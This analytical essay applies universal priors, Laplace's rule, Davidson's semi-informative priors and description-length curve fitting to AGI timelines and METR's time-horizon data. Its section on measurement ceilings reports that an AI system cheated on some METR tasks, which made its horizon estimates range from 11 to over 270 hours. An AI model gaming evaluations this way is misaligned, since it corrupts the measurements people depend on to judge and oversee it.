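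This is the most workable of the positions, but it requires giving up the idea that the prior is neutral. An economist who expects bottlenecks and an engineer who expects AI systems to automate AI research will choose different languages and get different forecasts. Because both priors are universal, each person still gives some weight to the other's view and can recover from a mistake with a bounded amount of extra prediction error. Neither prior can establish who is right before the data arrive, but the economist and the engineer can compute any bounded forecast in both languages. If the answer flips, as it does in the table, the forecast depends on the choice of language rather than on the record.

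Averaging over all universal machines does not avoid the choice of machine. Young proves that a weighted mixture of the priors of every universal machine is itself the universal prior of some machine. Someone still has to choose the weights, and different weights give a different prior, just as a different machine does.

### Putting the background knowledge first

Rathmanner and Hutter concede that when a record is short, a forecaster can choose a machine that predicts any continuation they like. They propose putting all of science in front of the record or supplying it as a second input. Putting science in front makes the whole string long, so they expect the choice of machine to have little effect on the prediction.

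Background facts can count against a hypothesis only if it predicted them worse than its rival did. The endless rule and the 2030 rule could agree about every fact recorded up to 2026, in which case those facts would give no evidence for one rule over the other, however many we included.

However, a library can change how long the programs are. If it records hundreds of technologies that grew and then levelled off, a program can refer to that pattern instead of spelling it out, and the 2030 rule might be only 5 bits longer than the endless rule instead of 20. The library may also contain a manual for the other programming language, which would reduce the translator to a reference to the manual. The best argument for the remedy is that it can narrow both the gap between hypotheses and the gap between languages.

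But a gap of 5 bits still multiplies the odds by 32, which turns an even chance into 97 per cent. References also add to a program's length, and pointing to an arbitrary place in a terabyte of text takes about 40 bits. A good code has shorter references for the passages that programs use most, but the forecaster has to choose that code, because it is part of the machine.

Rathmanner and Hutter also argue that background knowledge should never slow learning down, because a program can ignore the extra input and so no hypothesis gets longer. This is true of the total error bound, which depends only on the length of the true hypothesis, but a particular forecast depends on the relative lengths of the hypotheses. If the background knowledge shortens the true hypothesis by 5 bits and a false one by 15, the odds of the true hypothesis against the false one fall by a factor of about a thousand.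 Background knowledge full of examples of plateaus would have this effect if AI progress turned out not to plateau.

The prior is still formally universal, since every program keeps some weight, but in practice the forecaster has to decide what goes into the library and how to arrange it. Histories of railways and electrification shorten the description of a plateau, and models of automated research shorten that of an acceleration. The arrangement matters too, because joining separate records into one string can, as Young warns, add information that none of them contained, for instance if somebody has sorted them.

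Hutter describes a subjective prior as the result of starting from an objective prior and making all past experience explicit. Nobody can do that calculation for someone with twenty years of experience in AI. A forecaster who claims to have conditioned a universal prior on all of science has therefore judged which hypotheses are easy to state, given what people know. That judgement may be good, but any reason to trust it comes from the forecaster's knowledge of AI, not from the theorems about universal priors.

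## Dating a milestone that has never been reached

Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability often start from the fact that it hasn't done so yet. If the milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can, the yearly record from 1956 to the end of 2025 is a string of seventy zeros, one for each year without AGI. The record is so simple that one can work out by hand much of what a universal prior implies about it.

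### The probability of a first success

Under a universal prior, as Hutter shows, the probability that a run of n identical observations ends at the next one is

M(1 | n zeros) = 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor

where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the number n. The constant depends on the programming language.

The formula comes from the programs that print n zeros and then a 1. One of them contains the shortest description of n and an instruction to print that many zeros and then a 1. Its length is K(n) plus a fixed number of bits, so the probability can't be much lower than 2^−K(n). It also can't be much higher, because running any such program and counting the zeros gives n. Every such program is therefore a description of n, and the total weight of all descriptions of n is at most a constant times the weight of the shortest one. The forecast divides this probability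 by the total weight of all programs that fit the record so far. That total is never less than the weight of "print 0 forever", so the division changes only the constant.

A typical number n takes at least log₂ n bits to specify, because there are too few shorter codes to give each number up to n its own. It takes slightly more than that because the program must also mark where the number ends. Hutter gives an upper limit of log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, plus a constant. For most n, the forecast therefore falls slightly faster than 1/n but no faster than 1/(n × (log₂ n)²). After seventy failures, those two expressions are 1.4 per cent and 0.04 per cent. Ten more bits in the constant would change either figure by a factor of about a thousand, so we can use the theorem to describe how the forecast declines as failures accumulate, but not to calculate a probability for 2026.

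### Round numbers

K(n) rises unevenly. A typical number around a million takes 20 bits or more to specify, but a program can produce 1,048,576, which is 2^20, from the number 20 and an instruction to raise 2 to that power. If that program is 12 bits long, a universal prior gives the event at least 256 times as much probability on day 2^20 as on an ordinary day nearby.

Hutter admits that these spikes in probability look odd but does not find them completely absurd. Programmers did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000, and the number of cells in an early human embryo follows the powers of two. He adds that nothing exceptional happens on most such dates, and that the spikes can't be too large or too frequent because the probabilities have a finite total.

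No known process ties AGI to the number of years since 1956, and the spikes move when the forecaster changes the unit. A forecaster who counts weeks from January 1956 gets a raised probability in the middle of 2034, when the 4,096th week ends. One who counts months gets it in April 2041, when the 1,024th month ends. Both numbers are powers of two. Hutter smooths out the spikes by treating the length of the record as uncertain and averaging over the possible lengths. This suits AI well, since one could also date the field from Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence or from the first digital computers.

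### The probability of "never"

By Kraft's inequality, the values of 2^−K(n) over all n add up to at most one. When an event's yearly probabilities have a finite total, there is a positive chance that it never happens. If the probabilities fell only as fast as 1/n, their total would be infinite and the event would be certain to happen eventually.

The program "print 0 for ever" is short, and no number of zeros can rule it out. A program that prints its first 1 in a particular year is ruled out once that year passes without the milestone. So as long as the zeros continue, the share of the weight on "never" rises towards 100 per cent.

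The rule of succession, devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives the opposite answer. It assumes that every year has the same unknown probability p of success, and that before any observations all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The probability of n failures in a row is the average of (1 − p)^n over those values, which is 1/(n + 1). Dividing the result for n + 1 failures by the result for n gives the probability of one more failure, and what remains is the probability of success next time:

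P(success next | n failures) = 1/(n + 2)

After seventy years of failure, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/72, or 1.4 per cent, for success in the next year. The probability of k further failures after n failures is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), so the probability of ten more is 71/81, and the probability of a success within ten years is 12 per cent. The probability of k further failures approaches zero as k grows, so the rule gives "never" a probability of zero after any record of failure. Laplace applied the rule to 5,000 years of sunrises and put the chance of no sunrise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215, but the same assumptions make it certain that the sun will eventually fail to rise. Rathmanner and Hutter use the rule to illustrate the confirmation problem, which is that many formal theories of induction can never give a universal law a probability above zero.

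Hutter's simplest repair is to put half the prior on "never" and the other half on Laplace's assumptions. After n failures, the probability of "never" is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the probability of success next time is 1/(n + 2)². After seventy yearly failures, "never" has a probability of 98.6 per cent and success in the next year about 0.02 per cent. Much of the shift towards "never" occurs because Laplace's rule gives even odds of success in the first year, which makes a long run of failures strong evidence against it.

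A prior shaped more like the universal one shifts less. For example, one such prior puts half its weight on "never" and spreads the rest over waiting times of n years, where n is at least two, in proportion to 1/(n × (log₂ n)²). After seventy zeros, it gives "never" a probability of 90 per cent and success within the next ten years 0.3 per cent. If it starts with no weight on "never", it gives success within those ten years 3 per cent, a quarter of Laplace's figure.

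Hutter counts the ability to confirm "never" as an advantage, because scientists come to believe that all ravens are black after seeing only a small fraction of them. The advantage is less clear for inventions, since every invention has an unbroken row of zeros until it arrives. George Cayley designed a fixed-wing aircraft in 1799, and the Wright brothers first flew one under power in 1903. After the 104 yearly failures in between, Hutter's half-and-half prior would have given "never" a probability of 99 per cent. But perpetual motion has an even longer row of zeros, and "never" is the right answer in that case. Telling the two cases apart requires physics, because both records contain only zeros before the first success, if one ever comes.

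### Semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but adds some outside knowledge. Davidson imagines someone isolated since 1956 who has received only yearly figures for the inputs to AI research and the news that nobody has built AGI. He defines AGI as software that can match any person at nearly all cognitive work for no more than the person would cost.

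Laplace's rule gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, based on 64 failures, one for each year from the start of the field to 2020. Davidson considers this far too high, because the rule also implies a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year of research and 91 per cent within the first ten. These early figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success within the first ten years rises from 91 to 99 per cent.

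His remedy is to choose the first-trial probability, the chance of success on the first attempt, instead of accepting Laplace's one half. In the version he mostly uses, the update after n failures is

P(success next | n failures) = 1/(1/ftp + n)

where ftp is the first-trial probability. With an ftp of 1/300, the chance in the first year is 1/300, and after seventy failures it is 1/370. There is an even chance of success within the first 299 trials. A further setting, the number of "virtual successes", controls how fast the estimate falls. The formula uses one virtual success, and replacing it with one half would make each failure count double. Davidson finds that this matters little when the first-trial probability is low.

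To choose the first-trial probability, he looks at four groups of comparable cases:

- Scientific fields have often built the ambitious technologies they set out to build. He lists eleven examples with a median completion time of 75 years. Adjusting for the failures that such a list leaves out, he takes a 25 per cent chance of success within a century as a conservative estimate, which corresponds to 1/300.
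- In 2020 researchers were trying to build perhaps ten technologies that could transform society. He expects fewer than half of one to arrive per decade, which suggests a value below 1/100.
- Inventions that transform work and society are very rare. Assuming there have been two, he gets an upper limit of 1/130.
- Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. He thinks this comparison is the least informative.

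Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and says one could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He settles on 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. If time is counted in calendar years, 1/300 gives about a 4 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

The table applies the rules so far to the same seventy failures. The rows with falling weights are illustrations.

| Prior | Success in the next year | Success within ten years | Never |
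|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1.4% | 12% | 0 |
| Laplace, with half the prior on "never" | 0.02% | 0.2% | 98.6% |
| Weights falling as 1/(n × (log₂ n)²) | 0.3% | 3% | 0 |
| The same, with half the prior on "never" | 0.03% | 0.3% | 90% |
| Davidson, first-trial probability 1/300 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 0 |

Laplace's ten-year figure is less than five times Davidson's, a difference of just over two bits. The unknown constant in Hutter's theorem can easily be larger than that, so a forecaster cannot use the theorem to determine which figure is more accurate.

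### Counting research instead of years

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort in a field that has grown from a few people to tens of thousands, so Davidson tries two other definitions of a trial.

In one version of the calculation, each 1 per cent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI counts as a trial. Davidson sets the probability that the first trial succeeds so that a field growing at 4.3 per cent a year, the average for American research since 1930, gets the same forecast as when each calendar year is a trial. Publication counts suggest that AI research grows at about 11 per cent a year. At that rate more trials take place each year, and the probability of AGI by 2036 doubles from 4 to 8 per cent.

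In the other, each 1 per cent increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system is a trial. This requires a conversion rate between research and computing, which Davidson takes from an OpenAI study of image recognition. In that study, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result 44-fold in seven years. Efficiency therefore doubled about five and a half times while total research effort roughly doubled once. The resulting probability for 2036 is 7 per cent if the largest training run then costs $100 million and 13 per cent if it costs $100 billion. His central figure becomes 15 per cent after he averages in estimates based on the computation done by human brains and by evolution.

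He combines these into a mixture that initially gives each definition of a trial 30 per cent of the weight and the hypothesis that AGI is impossible the remaining 10 per cent. Each then gains or loses weight according to how probable it made the failures up to 2020. This gives central estimates of 8 per cent for AGI by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. The low and high estimates for 2036 are 1 and 18 per cent. Davidson also calculated that the 2036 estimate would fall to 4.6 per cent if 2025 ended without AGI. That is now the relevant figure, although it still relies on his 2021 assumptions about growth in research and computing.

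The probability that AGI is impossible also depends heavily on the other hypotheses in the mixture. If it starts at 20 per cent, the failures up to 2020 raise it to only 23 per cent when the first-trial probability is 1/300, but to 67 per cent when it is 1/10. Davidson takes such a large jump as a reason to reject high first-trial probabilities. He gives impossibility a low initial weight because human beings already show that general intelligence can exist, which is evidence from outside the record of failures.

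### Objections to the method

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated explanation of Davidson's report, notes that the conclusions depend heavily on the choice of comparable cases. It mistakenly gives his first-trial probability as 4 per cent, which is his calendar-year result for 2036. Using 4 per cent in the formula instead of 1/300 would raise that result from about 4 to 15 per cent, which illustrates how sensitive the result is to the inputs.

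The model also assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, even in 1957. But researchers have to solve many problems in sequence, so the chance should start near zero and rise. Davidson tested models with several stages and found that after about fifty years they agreed with his to within a factor of two. That agreement depends on not knowing how many stages remain. If a forecaster knows that three independent problems are still unsolved, and applies Laplace's rule to each of them from 1956, the probability of solving all three by 2036 is 0.8 per cent, 25 times lower than the 20 per cent for a single problem.

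Davidson acknowledges that his framework leaves out how close current systems are to AGI and how fast they are improving, which some people consider the most important evidence. He presents the result as a starting point to combine with that evidence. He also writes that the work made him less willing to trust priors justified by simplicity or symmetry, and that a prior should draw on comparable cases wherever possible. His advice is about rules such as Laplace's, but it also counts against a universal prior if the forecaster gives it only the zeros.

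### What seventy failures rule out

If the chance of building AGI had been 10 per cent every year since 1956, the probability of seventy years of failure would be about 1 in 1,600. With a yearly chance of 1 per cent it would be about one half, and with 0.1 per cent it would be 93 per cent. The record therefore favours 1 per cent over 10 per cent by a factor of about 800, but 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by less than a factor of two. It is strong evidence that AGI has not been easy all along, but it hardly shows whether the task takes a century or a millennium.

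The record also cannot distinguish "never" from a hypothesis that made success impossible until now, such as one that requires more computing power than anybody could afford before 2030, since both give the seventy zeros a probability of one.

Davidson similarly concludes that, in his framework, the failures mainly limit how confident one can be that AGI will arrive soon. Forecasters who put the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5 per cent do so mostly because they believe the task looked likely to take centuries before anybody started. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, seventy failures lower the yearly chance only to 1/1070.

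### Evidence beyond the zeros

Laplace's rule gives a 26 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2050, and Davidson's calendar-year version gives 6 per cent. A forecaster who puts the chance at 40 per cent therefore needs either a more optimistic prior than any in the table or evidence other than the failures so far.

Some of that evidence is knowledge of what the milestone requires. The forecasting website Metaculus, for example, has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". The first requires a single system that can pass a Turing test, do well on tests of language understanding and school mathematics, and learn a difficult video game. The requirements for the second include passing a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, scoring highly on academic and programming questions, and directing the assembly of a model car.

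If nobody had met either definition by the end of 2025, both milestones have the same seventy zeros, so a rule that uses only the zeros must give them the same date. Someone who has read the requirements would expect the second milestone to take longer, and could also compare each milestone's requirements with what existing systems do.

Laplace's rule gives a 9 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2032. Raising that to even odds requires other evidence that is about ten times as probable if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Davidson's calendar-year version gives 2 per cent, so the evidence would have to be about fifty times as probable. Rapid growth in measured capabilities could be evidence that strong for a forecaster who expects the growth to continue, but one who expects it to stall has much less reason to move from the starting figure.

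## Choosing between AI trend curves by description length

Whether a forecaster expects the growth in measured AI capabilities to continue depends on which curve they fit to the data. The universal prior would weigh every computable curve at once, which nobody can do. Minimum description length (MDL) applies the same principle to a short list of curves chosen by a person. It is the most usable method related to the universal prior because the whole calculation fits in a spreadsheet.

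### Counting the bits

Jorma Rissanen, a Finnish information theorist, proposed MDL in 1978. Suppose you want to send a set of measurements to someone who already knows their dates. As with a noisy hypothesis under the universal prior, the message gives a curve and then the scatter around it, and MDL picks the curve that makes the whole message shortest:

total bits = bits for the form of the curve + (k/2) × log₂ n + bits for the residuals

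Here k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of measurements, and the residuals are the gaps between the curve and the measurements.

The middle term reflects how precisely n measurements can determine a parameter. The typical error in a fitted parameter shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and digits finer than that error describe only noise. Without those digits, each parameter takes about ½ log₂ n bits to state, or 1.5 bits for eight measurements.

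The residual term is a log loss. If measurements are normally distributed around the curve with standard deviation σ, a measurement that is off the curve by r adds r²/(2σ² ln 2) bits, plus a constant that is the same for every curve. Ignoring the constant, a miss of one standard deviation adds 0.7 bits and a miss of three adds 6.5.

The formula is an approximation for large n. It omits a constant for each parameter, which depends on the range of values the sender thought plausible beforehand. Both that constant and the number of bits needed to specify the form of the curve depend on the description language.

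MDL in its usual form keeps the curve with the shortest message and discards the others. A mixture keeps all of them and weights each by 2^(−L), where L is the total length of its message in bits. Using a mixture has little effect on how well we describe past data, but it can change a forecast enormously.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit, publishes the best-known series of time horizons. For each AI system, it fits a curve relating the success rate on a set of software tasks to task length. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of several systems (METR, 2026). The table lists these systems by release date and adds GPT-4o, whose figure comes from a check that METR ran on the new tasks.

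| AI system | Released | Horizon in minutes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 | 3–10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 | 58–170 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

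METR calculates that the horizon of leading systems has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The 196-day figure relies on older estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not re-test. The three rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year. Two more years of growth from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would bring the horizon to about 70 hours at the 196-day rate, 250 hours at the 131-day rate and 1,600 hours at the 89-day rate. Even a forecaster who is certain that growth is exponential therefore has to decide which start date to use for the data.

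### Four curves through eight points

The following comparison uses METR's eight horizons. The fits, bit counts, weights and projections are original arithmetic for illustration, not METR's.

All four curves describe the base-2 logarithm of the horizon, so residuals are measured in doublings. METR's intervals extend by roughly a factor of two in each direction. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a doubling, which the calculation uses throughout. Specifying any one of the four forms takes two bits, so those bits don't affect the comparison.

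The steady exponential has two parameters, a starting level and a growth rate. Its best fit doubles every 131 days, which agrees with METR's figure for the period since 2023, but it fits badly in the middle of the record, where it gives GPT-4o a horizon of 14.5 minutes, nearly three times the measured value.

The broken exponential has two growth rates and a date when it switches from the first to the second. In the best fit, the horizon hardly grows until March 2024 and then doubles every 90 days.

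On the accelerating curve, each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, about 13 per cent in the best fit. Because the doubling times shrink geometrically, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, and the fitted curve becomes infinite in May 2027.

A logistic curve rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. Fitting it to the horizon in minutes, with errors measured in doublings, gives an infinitely high ceiling because growth over these three years sped up more than it slowed down. The result is the steady exponential with an extra parameter that doesn't improve the fit. The comparison therefore fits the logistic curve to the number of doublings. This S-curve rises from 3.3 minutes to a ceiling of 6.4 hours and is steepest in January 2025.

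| Curve | Parameters | Parameter bits | Residual bits | Total | Weight | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 4 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 6.7 | 70% | 6.4 hours |
| Broken exponential | 4 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 30% | about 2,000 hours |
| Accelerating | 3 | 4.5 | 8.6 | 13.1 | 0.8% | infinite |
| Steady exponential | 2 | 3.0 | 13.3 | 16.3 | 0.1% | about 220 hours |

The description lengths of the two leading curves differ by little more than one bit, but their projections for November 2027 differ by a factor of 300. One projects that AI systems will be able to do tasks that take 6.4 hours, less than a day's work, while the other projects about 2,000 hours, or about a year's work. MDL in its usual form would report only the 6.4 hours. The mixture of all four curves gives a 30 per cent chance that the horizon will reach about 2,000 hours. Keeping all four shortens the description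 of the past data by only half a bit, so those data show almost nothing of what a forecaster loses by discarding three of them.

The ranking also depends on how much scatter one allows. Suppose releases scatter around the trend by a whole doubling instead of half of one, because companies differ and progress is uneven. Each residual then adds a quarter as many bits, and the four totals lie within half a bit of each other. The weight of the steady exponential rises from 0.1 to 26 per cent, and all four weights lie between 21 and 29 per cent.

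Revisions to the data have a smaller effect here. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had made the fitted success curves too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20 per cent. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces figures from METR's current data file, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours (294 minutes). Changing that one value widens the S-curve's lead from 1.2 to about 1.6 bits and lowers the broken exponential's projection to about 1,800 hours.

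The S-curve leads partly because the table begins with two versions of GPT-4 that have nearly equal horizons, which a curve with a flat start fits well. Its floor of 3.3 minutes is far too high for the years before 2023, when GPT-2 and GPT-3 could manage only much shorter tasks. A longer record would count against the S-curve, but METR's older estimates come from a different set of tasks.

### Two new records in 2026

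The four fits use data from 2025 and earlier, so measurements from 2026 can test them. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, has a corrected horizon of 12.0 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, has one of 17.4 hours. The table compares these horizons with the fitted curves.

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 12.0 hours | 17.4 hours |
| S-curve | 5.7 hours | 5.9 hours |
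| Steady exponential | 6.9 hours | 9.5 hours |
| Broken exponential | 13.0 hours | 20.7 hours |
| Accelerating | 15.8 hours | 32.9 hours |

The broken exponential did best. Both new measurements have wide intervals, from 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6 and from 8.5 to 55.1 hours for Mythos Preview. The S-curve was ahead before these measurements were added, but even allowing for their uncertainty, the odds are now about ten to one against it.

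However, an S-curve refitted to all ten measurements levels off at about 23 hours instead of 6.4, and its total description length is again within one bit of the broken exponential's. Description length can rule out a particular ceiling once the data pass it, but not a ceiling slightly above the latest measurement. METR gives the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can move the fitted ceiling enormously.

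The test also depends on which systems and tasks one counts. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from early 2026, have horizons of 5.7 and 6.4 hours, close to the original S-curve. A forecaster who counted every major release, not only those that set records, would have had less reason to abandon that curve. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon using only unpublished tasks, it fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, very near the steady exponential. Most of the difference came from a few public tasks in machine-learning research. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR considers the scores legitimate.

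### Acceleration in AI 2027

The best-known argument over the choice of curve concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a group called the AI Futures Project. Its supporting model forecast when AI would match a human AI researcher's coding at thirty times the speed and a thirtieth of the cost. One version of the model extrapolated METR's 80 per cent time horizon and gave about 40 per cent probability each to an exponential and to a curve on which every doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, wrote out the formula that this description implies:

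H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ is the first doubling time, and α is the fraction by which each doubling time is shorter than the last. The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when t reaches T₀/α. With the model's central values of 4.5 months and 10 per cent, that happens after 45 months.

The starting horizon does not appear in T₀/α. titotal, a computational physicist, points out that someone could start from a horizon of a nanosecond and set the target at a trillion years of work, and the curve would still reach it on schedule. A Reddit user cut the starting horizon in the group's simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026. titotal also objects that the model treated the 10 per cent as certain, although few other numbers had as much influence on the result.

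The group based its case for acceleration partly on the recent speed-up and partly on an argument about skills. It suggested that someone who can do a one-month project needs few new skills to do a two-month project, while going from one day to two requires more new skills. titotal doubts this, because tutorials and worked examples are plentiful for short tasks and scarce for year-long ones. A further argument, from the AI Futures Project, is that if AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, "the trend must shoot to infinity in finite time". One reader called such curves unphysical and defended the exponential as usually the right choice.

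The argument from eventual superiority does not give a date, and METR's record barely narrows it down. On the eight points above, moving the date at which the curve reaches infinity from May 2027 to January 2029 adds less than one bit to the description length. The record also supports acceleration itself only weakly. The accelerating curve's description is three bits shorter than the steady exponential's but five bits longer than the broken exponential's, which favours titotal's reading that growth may simply have switched to a faster rate. That result depends on assuming a scatter of half a doubling. With a scatter of a whole doubling, the accelerating curve's description length is within a fifth of a bit of the broken exponential's.

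In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the group conceded important limitations and "a few outright errors", but maintained that modelling combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic moved the median date in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029 under co-author Eli Lifland's settings. In early 2026, however, the AI Futures Project reported that its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had brought forward his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The first reason it listed was the switch to METR's enlarged set of tasks.

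titotal is right that the formula builds in the explosion, so a simulation that uses it is not independent evidence that an explosion will happen. But the data alone don't determine a curve, and a forecaster who rejects the accelerating curve has to give a reason for assigning it a low prior weight. MDL makes that weight explicit by assigning the form of the curve a length in bits, though it doesn't determine what that length should be.

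### Counting errors in minutes

Other researchers have found a slowdown in the same series. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's earlier estimates for fifteen leading systems, the latest from November 2025. Growth on this curve stopped accelerating on 6 June 2025. The logistic curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

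Those figures measure errors in minutes, which explains most of the conflict with METR. Minimising squared errors in minutes gives the longest horizons the most weight, since a 10% error on a 200-minute horizon adds far more to the total than a 50% error on a 4-minute one. In MDL terms, this assumes that every measurement has the same uncertainty in minutes, but METR's interval is about five minutes wide for GPT-4 and more than nine hours wide for Claude Opus 4.5. Measuring errors in doublings suits the data better, and on that scale a logistic curve for the horizon in minutes has no advantage. Ge and colleagues call the comparison unfair, because METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, while they measured its errors in minutes.

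In their more interesting proposal, a system's horizon is the product of a base capability, which comes mainly from scaling up data and model size, and a multiplier for reasoning, which companies began to train deliberately in 2024. Each follows its own logistic curve. The fitted curve for base capability is steepest in November 2024, and the one for reasoning is steepest in June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several such curves can look roughly exponential as long as new components keep arriving, and then levels off.

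This gives a forecaster a reason to expect a plateau without relying on another curve fit. The forecast then depends on whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming, which Ge and colleagues leave to people who know the field. They do not claim to have refuted the exponential trend, and they call its continuation plausible.

The two-component projection and METR's exponential stay close until about 3 July 2026 and then separate. METR last added a system to its series in May 2026, so the series has no data from after the separation.

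### Whether growth changed in 2024

Some evidence from outside METR's series also supports the broken exponential. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the index's method, tested the historical data for an acceleration and found a break in April 2024. Progress on the paper's scale rose from 0.352 to 0.689 a year, a factor of 1.95, just short of the factor of two that the paper required for a detection. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the same break in the index's current units as a rise from roughly 8 to 16 points a year.

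The break in the METR fit comes about a month before Epoch's date of mid-April 2024, which is from a different dataset. If a forecaster fixes the break at Epoch's date, the broken exponential has one fewer parameter to encode. It fits slightly worse, but its total falls from 8.0 to 6.6 bits, reversing the ranking by putting it just below the S-curve's 6.7.

The support is weaker than two independent discoveries would be, because both series measure largely the same AI systems. An unusually strong group of releases in late 2024 and 2025 would bend both. The index also uses a scale on which steady improvement is a straight line, not an exponential. It can be used to confirm an acceleration, but not to predict how many hours of work a future system will manage.

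After finding one break, it is natural to look for the next. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing research experiments and expresses the systems' performance as a compute multiplier. It fitted separate trends before and after each possible date and chose the date where splitting the data improved the fit most, which was December 2025. Because such a search tries many dates and reports the best, it can find a break by chance when there are few systems. MDL guards against this by counting the bits needed to specify the date. But if growth has changed twice within two years, a projection that assumes no further change until late 2027 needs more justification than a good fit to the data.

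### When the measure reaches its ceiling

A benchmark scored from 0 to 100 per cent has to level off, however much AI systems improve. METR designed the time horizon to avoid this, but the measure is still limited by the length of the tasks used to estimate it. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long.

Cheating makes long horizons even harder to measure. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI system from 2026, cheated on some of the tasks. Metavert reports that the system's horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those attempts, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust. A forecaster could use 11 hours as evidence of a plateau or 270 as evidence of acceleration, so the choice of curve would depend on how METR scores cheating.

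If future systems solve nearly all the tasks, the record might stop rising because METR has run out of long tasks. An S-curve would then describe the record well, and MDL would correctly select it, but a forecaster would be wrong to read the ceiling as a limit on AI. A universal prior carries the same risk because it predicts whatever string the forecaster supplies, including any faults in how the data were measured.

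The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

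Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their models predict held-out results better than the version of METR's method they used as a baseline. Their estimates differ most from the baseline's for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where some fall outside METR's 95 per cent intervals. All three pre-2025 systems in the worked example lie in that range, so the size and date of the example's break depend on the least settled measurements. Nguyen and Fithian also note that tasks longer than METR's current ones, which go up to about 30 hours, could bring another flat or steep stretch, which would bend the record even if AI systems kept improving at the same rate.

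Curve fitting fails for tasks that no AI system can yet do. METR can fit a trend because even GPT-4 completed some of its tasks. If every system so far has scored zero on a kind of work, the fitted trend is a flat line at zero, whichever form of curve the forecaster chooses. The forecaster then has to judge from other evidence whether success at well-specified software tasks will carry over to that work.

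## Why the prior cannot be computed, and how far enumeration reaches

Replacing four trend curves with the universal prior would require a forecaster to weigh every program. No computer can finish that calculation or work out how close it has come. Even a search limited to short programs becomes infeasible long before the limit reaches the length of an ordinary line of code.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

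In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a logic of induction. He held that a universal method should eventually detect every computable pattern and that a computer should be able to calculate its forecasts. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no method meets both conditions.

Any forecaster whose probabilities a computer can calculate fails to converge on some computable sequence. Such a sequence can be built one bit at a time. The next bit is 1 if the forecaster, given the bits so far, assigns a 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. The forecaster therefore never gives more than 50 per cent to the bit that comes next, so it never converges on the sequence. The sequence is computable because a program can run the forecaster and apply this rule to print each bit.

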